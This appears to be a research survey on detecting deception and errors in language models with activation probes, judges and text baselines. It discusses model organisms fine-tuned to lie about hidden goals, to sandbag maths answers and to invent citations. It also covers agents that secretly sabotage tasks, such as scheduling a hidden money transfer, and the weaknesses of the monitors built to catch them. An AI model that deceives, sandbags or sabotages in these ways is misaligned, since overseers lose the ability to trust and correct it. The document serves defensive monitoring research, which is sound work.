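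The 0.918 is for the layer, 35, and the combination of tokens that worked best for this transfer in Luikham's experiment. In one run, the same kind of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at layers 20 and 25, 0.64 at layer 30 and 0.87 at layer 35. A related probe was trained and tested on reply tokens to distinguish honest replies from fabrications and omissions. After training on instructed deception, it identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Both settings also used scenarios from the same generator, so the experiment gives little evidence about transfer to a different format. It does weaken the idea that instructed and spontaneous lies have nothing in common inside the model, because the directions that separate honest from deceptive replies in the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Unrelated directions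 would be near 0.01.

### Whether there are several kinds of deception

Poor transfer might also mean that a model represents different lies in different ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have truth directions ranging from general to specific. On Llama 3.3 70B, they trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes worked well on one another's data but scored only about 0.55 on an "expectation-inverted" dataset and on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

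The second failure comes partly from how the inverted dataset defines a lie. Its prompts ask for dishonest statements, so a true statement counts as a lie because it violates what the user expects. A perfect detector of falsehood would rank these examples backwards. The sycophancy result is better evidence for a real difference. Probes trained on the factual kinds of statement reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model, before chat training, and 0.62 after it. Flaws in the datasets alone do not obviously explain why chat training would widen the gap.

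A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists even though training on one dataset usually misses it. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie, so this result doesn't show whether it would detect a new kind. Al Zami and colleagues tested this by training a probe on five datasets and testing it on the sixth, holding out each dataset in turn. Mean AUROC was 0.850, well above the 0.732 of probes trained on a single dataset but far from perfect.

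Ying and colleagues also showed that the angle between two probes can be misleading. They compare weight vectors w_A and w_B with a cosine that takes account of how the test activations vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, so the probes look unrelated. But if the activations are uncorrelated across the two axes and their variance is 100 times as large along the first as along the second, the similarity computed with Σ is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, and the probes would rank examples almost identically. The fact that two probes are nearly perpendicular is therefore weak evidence that there are separate kinds of deception.

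This measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer in their data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In a separate test by Al Zami and colleagues, which used directions derived from role-play, the figures were 67% and 41%. Computing the measure requires a probe trained on the target dataset, so it can explain a failure afterwards but can't predict one on a kind of lie without labels.

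The controlled experiments suggest that shortcuts are the main cause of poor transfer. Removing a shortcut from the training data greatly improved results on the same model, and much of one apparent success disappeared when the wording was held fixed. Off-policy text makes transfer worse, but using on-policy text did not fix it. The choice of tokens and layer can reverse an individual result. Separate representations probably also make transfer harder for sycophancy, but the failures on most other kinds of lie can be explained without them.

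### One general detector or one for each threat

Citing the differences between datasets, Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organization decide which kind of deception it is worried about and build a probe for it. Their probes trained on a test dataset's own examples reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so a designer with examples of the target deception can get a high score, though shortcuts may contribute to it. For cases without such examples, they wrote instructions aimed at 16 types of deception and tested the resulting probes on generated scenarios of each type. The probe matched to the scenario type beat the default probe for 12 of the 16 types and ranked among the top three targeted probes for eight.

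These results give targeting limited support. The matched probe ranked in the top three in eight of 16 cases, well above the about three expected if the probes were interchangeable. But the scenarios also told the model, in different words, to show the named behavior, which makes the match easier than it would be with spontaneous deception. The 16 types are also not very distinct. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. On sandbagging, the best targeted probe reached only 0.657.

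Running many targeted probes also produces more false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies, and their errors are independent, about 15% of honest replies raise at least one alarm. To keep the total near 1%, each probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.06%, and would catch fewer lies. An organization concerned about only one kind of deception avoids this problem, but has no protection against kinds it did not anticipate.

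The strongest evidence for a general detector comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balancing honest and false replies and controlling for length and number of messages. Nearly all the text is off-policy for the models they probed. They trained several kinds of probe, including a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once. More training data improved detection in a new setting, where agents secretly pursued a side task, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. Probes trained on off-policy text can therefore transfer to new settings when the data are broad enough.

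That experiment does not show how much variety helps, because each training set drew equally on all 28 sources and only the number of transcripts changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tailored the detector to one group of agent tasks. It reads the model's activations after a follow-up question, and they made that question more specific for those tasks because a general one gave false positives on long transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, found that combining more kinds of lie did not improve their fine-tuned detectors on new kinds. Those detectors were trained on about 5,000 examples at a time and did most of their learning in the first 400, so the two studies' results may differ because of scale, labels or the type of detector.

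A general deception detector doesn't have to be trained on lies. Al Zami and colleagues averaged a model's activations for deceptive characters, subtracted the average for honest characters, and used the difference as a direction. On Llama, this method had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the transfer tests, against 0.732 for ordinary probes. On Qwen2.5-72B, it had 0.453, against 0.559 for ordinary probes. On lies about what the model knows, the method's score depended mostly on how the denial was worded.

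Broad training looks like the better starting point for a monitor that must handle unknown kinds of deception, with a targeted probe added where the threat is specific and examples exist. A study could settle the dispute by comparing a general detector with a set of targeted probes on a kind of deception left out of training, at the same total false positive rate, but none of these studies does this.

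## Deception probes on new models and on models trained to lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed Apollo's deception probe on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it on lies elicited by prompts. Retraining the probe on other models has mostly worked. Probes did much worse on models fine-tuned to lie, although a study from October 2026 reports far better scores.

### Retraining the probe on 31 models

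Cooney and colleagues needed a test that would suit every model, so they built one from trivia questions. They paired each question with two system prompts, one that encourages honesty and one that uses direct instruction, pressure or role-play to encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. The test, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 examples and uses 64 prompts of each kind. A role-playing model may come to believe its false answer, so they use the test mainly to compare detectors.

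Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on each of 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. Median balanced accuracy was 0.84, with a low of 0.64 on Qwen3 4B and a high of 0.95 on three models. If the false positive rate on honest trivia answers was also 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 means the probe caught about 69% of the lies, since (0.69 + 0.99)/2 = 0.84. The method therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Llama. However, they chose the layer and the type of classifier using 3,000 further examples from Varied Deception. Those examples had different questions and prompts from the test set, so no test data leaked, but the settings still suit this kind of lie.

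Cooney and colleagues also tested three other detectors: a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions; a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply; and a new probe, the did-you-lie probe. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. The table groups the 31 models by that index and gives the median balanced accuracy in each group.

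| Capability index | Models | Apollo's probe | Did-you-lie probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–19 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 23–39 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 42–54 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

For Apollo's probe, the improvement is almost entirely among the less capable models. Capability also differs from size. The probe scored 0.89 on Qwen3.5 4B, but 0.84 on both Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested. More capable models also tend to be newer, so the correlation may partly reflect changes in how developers train them.

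To use the did-you-lie probe, researchers ask the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and apply the probe to the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For training, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a city is in. Some system prompts told the model to be honest, some to lie and then confess, and some to lie and then deny it. In this data "yes" always follows a lie, but "no" can follow a lie or an honest answer, so the probe can't distinguish lies from honest answers by the yes or no alone.

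The new probe's median on Varied Deception was 0.82, slightly below that of Apollo's probe, and it scored 0.68 on Gemma 4 31B, against 0.95 for Apollo's. It also scored only 0.171 on that model in the strict role-play test from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, although its AUROC was 1.000 on role-play answers that the model wrote itself.

### Why larger models can look worse

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models. The training data consisted of factual questions with an honest or a dishonest system prompt, and AUROC on new examples was at least 0.998 for every model. Kumar then changed the style of the text in eight ways, including pirate talk, slang and Shakespearean English. Mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model.

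Adding four of the styles to the training data restored detection. On the other four styles, mean AUROC was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the apparent effect of size. The retraining covered only two sizes, but it shows that the larger model's activations contained a usable signal. The choice of layer may also have contributed to the original gap. Scores on the clean data were almost perfect, so they gave little basis for choosing between layers, and the chosen layers were the 33rd of 34 in the smaller model and the 27th of 62 in the larger. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's probe scored 0.81 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.74 on the 12-billion-parameter version.

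More varied training data doesn't always improve a probe. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on the more varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues, its median score fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Its score on Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92, but its score on Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82. Those pairs vary the reason for deceiving, while Kumar varied the style of the text and tested on other changes of style.

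The probes in the style tests also probably don't detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the models may not have lied, because they sometimes gave the right answer despite the instruction to be dishonest. If a share q of the examples labeled deceptive is really honest, a perfect lie detector couldn't tell that share from the other honest examples, and its AUROC would be about 1 − q/2, or 0.80 to 0.86 here. Probes that score 0.998 must be detecting the instruction, whether or not the model obeyed it. The retrained probes may just detect that instruction in more styles.

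*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) found that size did hurt detection in a related task, recognizing when a model is concealing knowledge. Its classifiers did no better than chance on any model above 70 billion parameters. But the paper presents this as a limit of black-box auditing, which does not use activations, so it doesn't contradict the results for probes.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

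To test trained lying, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The organisms have seven hidden behaviors between them, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately doing badly on mathematics questions in English. For each behavior, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it and collected the model's replies under that prompt. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the replies, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt.

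They then asked each organism about its hidden behavior and about behaviors it did not have. For example, a Gender Secret model lies when it denies knowing the user's gender but is honest when it denies knowing the user's hair color. They trained new probes on every organism with the same method as before. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
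|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drops may be larger than the table shows. Cooney and colleagues say the figures for prompted lies come from the corresponding base models, but in their results for individual models, the did-you-lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models, both well above the table's 0.81. Apollo's probe scored 0.95 and 0.84 on the same models.

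### How much of the loss lies in the threshold

The fall in balanced accuracy for Apollo's probe is twice as large as its fall in AUROC, which suggests that the threshold is part of the problem. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can give is

best balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2)

On prompted lies, the probe's AUROC was 0.91, for which the formula gives a best-threshold score of 0.83. The probe scored 0.85, slightly above that limit, so its threshold was about as good as it could be. On trained lies, the AUROC was 0.75, which gives a best score of about 0.68, but the probe scored only 0.52. By this rough estimate, the threshold accounts for 0.16 of the 0.33 fall in score between prompted and trained lies, and poorer ranking accounts for the other 0.17.

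Even the best threshold would not make the probe a useful monitor, because it would flag about 32% of honest answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a catch rate of 9% and a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to what Cooney and colleagues measured. Their low score is therefore roughly what to expect from a strict threshold, even a correctly set one, when the probe ranks answers this poorly.

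The did-you-lie probe has the same AUROC, 0.75, so its higher balanced accuracy doesn't mean it ranks the answers better. To reach a balanced accuracy of 0.65 with 1% false alarms, it would have to catch 31% of the lies, far more than the 9% the formula predicts. It probably flagged more than 1% of the honest answers.

### Prompting the same behavior

Fine-tuning might have changed the models' activations in a way that broke the probes. To check this, Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt behind the Gender Secret organisms and asked it the same kind of question. Apollo's probe failed here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning alone can't explain its failure. The probe may have failed because it learned from statements of fact, while the lies in this test are denials that look almost the same as the honest answers.

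The did-you-lie probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its drop on the trained Gender Secret models probably comes from the fine-tuning. This control covers only one model and one of the three groups of behaviors, so the cause could differ for the invented citations or the mathematics questions.

### Why the judge did better

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the test favored it. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, so the judge could catch a lie by comparing the reply with the reasoning.

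Results on prompted lies show how much the judge depends on written reasoning. Four of the models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Gemma 3) normally answer without reasoning first. The judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on these models, while Apollo's probe scored 0.74 to 0.84.

### Better results with 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results for probes that also rely on a follow-up question. About three-quarters of their 163,016 training transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The falsehoods contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the same labels can serve for every model. In testing, they add a question, supply both possible answers, and subtract one probe score from the other:

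score = probe score after "No" − probe score after "Yes"

This form is for questions where "No" would be the lie. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the transcript that shifts both scores equally.

In their main test, agents secretly pursue a side task. In one episode, a user asked for help repaying friends after a holiday, and the agent also scheduled a transfer of 5,000 to an account specified in its secret task. Every step from the first act of sabotage onward counts as positive. Earlier steps and all steps by honest agents count as negative. The table gives the share of positive steps caught by a probe that uses the mean and covariance of the activations. SHADE-Arena and BashArena are sets of agent tasks.

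| Agent | SHADE-Arena, 1% false positives | SHADE-Arena, 5% false positives | BashArena, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 93.6% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 29.1% | 72.1% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 89.2% | 92% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test's own negative steps, so the false positive rates are guaranteed on that test but could drift in use. The rates are also per step. Qwen's SHADE-Arena episodes average about 31 steps, and if false alarms were independent, 27% of honest episodes of that length would contain at least one. In BashArena, which averages about 66 steps per episode, 48% would. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower both percentages. The probe also usually has several chances to catch a sabotage episode.

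The best type of probe also differs between agents. On Nemotron-3 Ultra in SHADE-Arena, a set of simple linear probes caught 45.6% at the 1% rate, more than the probe in the table. On Kimi K3, the linear probes caught only 16.4%. Someone with a new model would need labeled examples of sabotage to know which type to use.

### More data or easier tests

More training data clearly improved sabotage detection, and AUROC on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. Detection also improved with model size, but only up to 27 billion parameters. At the 1% rate, the probe in the table caught 14% of sabotage steps on Qwen3.5-2B, 46% on the 9-billion-parameter version, 75% on the 27-billion one, and 71% and 73% on the two largest.

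Sabotage is still easier to detect than a trained lie about a hidden goal, because the transcript contains the harmful actions and the agent's prompt includes instructions to take them. The prompt alone can't explain the scores, since the steps before the sabotage have the same prompt and count as negative. But the tailored follow-up question for BashArena mentions "a hidden side task", which someone running a general monitor would not know to ask about.

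The amount of data explains less of the hidden-goal results. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B, and on one they had made themselves. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two Gender Secret models, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at mathematics. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 in the earlier study. However, a baseline without any probe did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. It compares the organism's probabilities of admitting and denying that its answer was untruthful.

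That baseline uses none of the 163,016 transcripts, so much of the improvement probably comes from the test itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the organism's reasoning had flagged, and only honest denials that it had not flagged. They also left out the organisms based on Qwen 3.5, whose Gender Secret models had shown the hidden belief less consistently on new questions. Another of their tests, on false answers about politics from models developed in China, also leaves out the hard cases, because it includes only answers that a judge rated above 90 or below 10 on a 100-point scale of deceptiveness. AUROC on that test was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

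Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. When the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behavior, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They found a similar result with their own organism, which steers business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials, no more than the false positive rate. The model may not represent the goal as its own in that setting, in which case its denial is not a lie. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would find no sign of the goal.

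## What hidden states add to the text and the output probabilities

A detector can replicate on new data and new models and still owe its score to information available without opening the model. Simple baselines such as answer length, word counts and text similarity can expose a weak test, but each uses only one kind of evidence. To measure what activations contribute, researchers need to combine the text and the output probabilities into one strong baseline, add the hidden states under the same data split, and report the difference with its uncertainty:

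gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

A probe's own score is a poor measure of this gain. Combining a probe and a baseline that both score 0.90 could improve detection a lot if they make different mistakes, but not at all if they make the same ones.

The gain also depends on the choice of baseline. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text it reads. Anyone with the whole text and unlimited computing power could recompute them, so an ideal text detector would lose nothing by ignoring them. The gain measures how far a real text detector falls short of that ideal. The comparison is fair only if the baseline has all the text the model read. For example, Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt from their judge's transcript so that the judge could not see an instruction to lie.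 A probe on activations computed with the prompt in place would have an advantage over such a judge.

### A strong baseline on two tasks

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two cybersecurity tasks. One is multiple choice. In the other, which is open-ended, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalog identifier. An open-ended answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that does not exist, so a real but wrong identifier passes.

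The baseline has five parts:

- the identifier or letter that the model chose
- surface features, such as length
- the text of the answer
- the prompt
- generation signals, such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the agreement between repeated answers

A separate logistic regression scores each of the five parts, and another combines the scores. The full detector adds a sixth score, from a linear probe at 70% of the model's depth. The table gives AUROCs, with 95% intervals for the gain.

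| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |
| Multiple choice, Llama, full response in baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052) |

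In the abstract, the gains are about 0.004 and 0.039. The second figure is for Llama, after Li, Ma and Wang added the model's whole response to the baseline. The original baseline had ignored the explanation Llama usually gives for its choice.

Hidden states improve the results about ten times as much on multiple choice as on the open-ended task, mostly because the baseline makes more mistakes on multiple choice. When Llama's baseline ranks a wrong answer against an acceptable one on the open-ended task, it gets the order wrong for 2.9% of pairs, and adding hidden states removes about 14% of those mistakes. On multiple choice, it gets 23% of pairs wrong, and hidden states remove about 17% of those mistakes.

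The open-ended baseline may also be inflated. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier scores 0.983, and the same identifiers can occur in training and test data, so the classifier could memorize which ones are fake. Li, Ma and Wang also divided the identifiers into five blocks, used each block in turn as the test set, and judged answers only by identifiers from that block. The baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.004 to 0.029, the same as on multiple choice. This procedure also changed the labels, so memorization may not explain the whole difference, but 0.004 is a poor estimate of what hidden states add on unfamiliar identifiers.

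A weak baseline can make the gain from hidden states look much larger. Without the generation signals, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline scored 0.568 and the gain grew to 0.257, almost nine times the gain over the full baseline, even though the combined detector got worse. Even the full baseline is slightly too weak, because its five parts together scored 0.820 while the generation signals alone scored 0.826. Measured from 0.826, the gain is 0.023. The baseline also lacks semantic entropy and represents text only by word and character counts, so a stronger one might reduce the gain further. The gain also depends on how well the probe uses the activations. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero.

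### Errors that come from recall

One explanation for small gains is that hidden states and output probabilities both mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has often seen Barack Obama mentioned with Chicago. The model can use that association to answer correctly that he studied there, or to answer wrongly that he was born there. A model asked for the birthplace of an obscure person has no such association and may just produce a plausible city.

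To separate the two kinds of error, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. They trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, with these AUROCs:

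| Detector input | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

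The answer's probability already provides most of the information needed to detect unassociated errors. These made up 84% of Llama's errors, so hidden states would add little in a test on a random sample of errors. A subject's page views work almost as well as the probability, without using the model, which suggests that a probe could score highly by recognizing obscure subjects. Among the most viewed subjects, about 29% of errors were associated, so a detector tested mainly on obscure subjects would probably do worse on popular ones.

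Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. Their method produces part of this result by design, because it selects associated errors that resemble correct answers in one respect. They found the same resemblance when they corrupted other activations instead of blocking attention, which makes the result more convincing. But a score of 0.69 is still above chance, and the probe's lead over output probability is larger on associated errors (0.20) than on unassociated ones (0.07). Hidden states may therefore add most on the errors that are hard for every detector. Testing this would require a detector that combines the inputs, but Cheang and colleagues scored each one separately. Li, Ma and Wang did not divide their errors this way, so recall is a plausible but untested explanation for their small gains.

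### Geometric scores that change with the subject

Label-free geometric scores have a similar problem, because they also respond to the subject of the question. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three such scores on Llama-3.1-8B. The hidden score is much like EigenScore but measures the spread of the token vectors within one text instead of across several answers. Matrix entropy measures how evenly that spread is distributed across directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

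Yeats and colleagues used questions about the product of two numbers, the year of a historical event, or how many times a word occurs in a sequence. They fed the model ready-made answers and created errors by changing the number. For the largest errors, on multiplication, the hidden score and matrix entropy were best, with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 30. The attention score was best on history (0.75) and counting (0.65), both at layer 16. With the three subjects pooled, no score exceeded 0.60. Each figure is for the layer that scored best on the test data.

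Yeats and colleagues largely removed the effect of subject by comparing each answer's score with the scores of six versions in which the number was slightly higher or lower. AUROC on the pooled data then rose to as much as 0.96, even for the smallest errors. This method requires finding the number in the answer and running the model on seven versions of the text. The model's probabilities for the seven numbers might work as well, but Yeats and colleagues tested only geometric scores.

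### When a small gain matters

A detector with a slightly higher AUROC can catch many more cases at a strict threshold. Gao compared text-based baselines with combined detectors at thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless cases. The tasks were recognizing high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model will refuse or whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a tool's output.

| Task | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with activations | Caught, baseline | Caught, with activations |
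|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Future refusals | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 2.6% |

The 26-point gain on high-stakes requests has a 95% interval of 15 to 43 points, but it is measured against the weakest baseline, which uses only words. The threshold was also set at the highest score among 69 harmless calibration cases. At the threshold for 10% false alarms, the gain was 8 points, with an interval that includes zero. The result for refusals is more convincing because its baseline also used three forecasts from a larger language model that read the same prompt. Some requests appeared in both the training and test data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that did not, with an interval of 5 to 12.

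Adding activations showed no reliable benefit for detecting hidden instructions, where the test set had only 38 positive cases. On a fourth task, predicting failures of a web agent, adding them raised AUROC by 0.02, with an interval that includes zero, and there were too few calibration cases to set a threshold.

There is also some evidence that activations help when the wording of a request is misleading. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts on 15 models, and text classifiers on the same examples. They tested both on reworded requests, including harmful ones presented with a legitimate-sounding argument. With 2,000 training examples of each class, the median AUROC was 0.809 for a linear probe at the end of the request and 0.794 for a similar classifier on sentence vectors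 from a separate text model. The probe was clearly better on three models and clearly worse on one.

On the persuasively worded requests, however, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the text classifier's, and the advantage was clear on all 15 models. Because both detectors had the same training examples, this is good evidence for the argument about misleading text. The probe needed a lot of training data to gain this advantage. With 500 examples of each class, the text classifier had a higher overall AUROC than the probe, 0.80 compared with 0.77.

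Moving the probe to the last token before the reply can raise the catch rate further, but Mishra and colleagues found that the probe then mostly detects whether the model is about to refuse. Such a probe is least useful when a persuasive request has led the model to comply.

For deception, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) proposed a direct test that compares monitors with and without access to the model's internals. Cooney and colleagues ran a related comparison with their detector that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. When they replaced the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with the activations those questions produced, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Activations might still help if added to the probabilities, which this comparison did not test.

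### Cost and timing

A probe that adds no accuracy can still be worth using if it replaces a slower method. In the multiple-choice test by Li, Ma and Wang, one probe score matched or beat a baseline that used six responses per question. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes do about as well as small language-model monitors with orders of magnitude less computation. However, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that a probe adds almost no computation only when the monitored model has already processed the text and the system has kept its activations. Text from elsewhere needs another pass through the model.

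In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probe slowed Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe updates a running score at every token. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the model's four GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the fifth GPU lowered output per GPU by about 20%.

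Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful requests and actions in long agent sessions, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The researchers set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. But they trained the probe on about a million labeled passages and gave Kimi only a written policy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using activations and how much from training. On isolated requests, Kimi and two other language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

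The evidence on timing is stronger. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, and most of the probe's detections came before the answer began. The share of all attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the response fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not test how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

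## What a detector paper should report

Outsiders found many flaws in these studies only because the researchers had published more than a headline score. Cooney and colleagues, for example, could trace the threshold error in Apollo's deception probe because Apollo had released its code. A reporting standard would make such checks possible for every detector. The failures so far suggest nine items:

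| What to report | A problem it exposes |
|---|---|
| The source of every text, and whether the probed model wrote it | The PARALLAX comparison counted HaluBench as live-generated, though about two-thirds of it comes from HaluEval |
| A label audit on a random sample | A checking model flagged the answer key for 34% of the "lies" in one test |
| A text-only baseline | Word counts alone passed most in-distribution tests of harmful-prompt probes |
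| Results on whole datasets left out of training | AUROC for malicious prompts fell from 0.996 to 0.912 |
| Settings fixed on separate data, and every configuration tried | None of a jailbreak detector's 384 AUROCs was below 0.50, probably because its designers had reversed the low ones |
| One threshold rule for whole replies, with catch rates at stated false alarm rates | Apollo's probe caught 96% of role-play lies with the code's threshold and 73.2% with the paper's |
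| Confidence intervals | On 100 RAGTruth examples, a useless detector could score from 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Results on several models | One method for detecting lies scored 0.916 on Llama and 0.453 on Qwen |
| Scores, activations and code | The PARALLAX comparison gives AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 for the same probe on HaluEval |

Authors could include some of these items and still repeat the mistake. For example, a label audit can't give an overall error rate if its sample was chosen for disagreements, so the sample needs to be random. If auditors find 20 wrong labels among 200 random replies, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 15%.

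A text-only baseline should score one reply at a time, without access to the correct answer. Papers should report results on held-out datasets both separately and pooled. Fomin notes that harmless datasets with near-perfect accuracy in both kinds of test pull the average gap toward zero. On five datasets with a real mixture of harmless and malicious prompts, the gap was 12.5 points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled AUROC. Researchers should also check for near-duplicates across datasets, as Fomin did, because leaving out a dataset proves little if a near-copy stays in the training data.

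A paper should report how many whole replies exceed the threshold, both in the calibration set and among the honest replies in the test set. The calibration count would have exposed Apollo's error immediately.

### Leakage and the REFORMS checklist

Other sciences ran into similar problems when they adopted machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers from 17 fields, which together reported leakage in 294 studies. They also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war. All four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression had leakage. Correcting it removed the advantage in three and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth.

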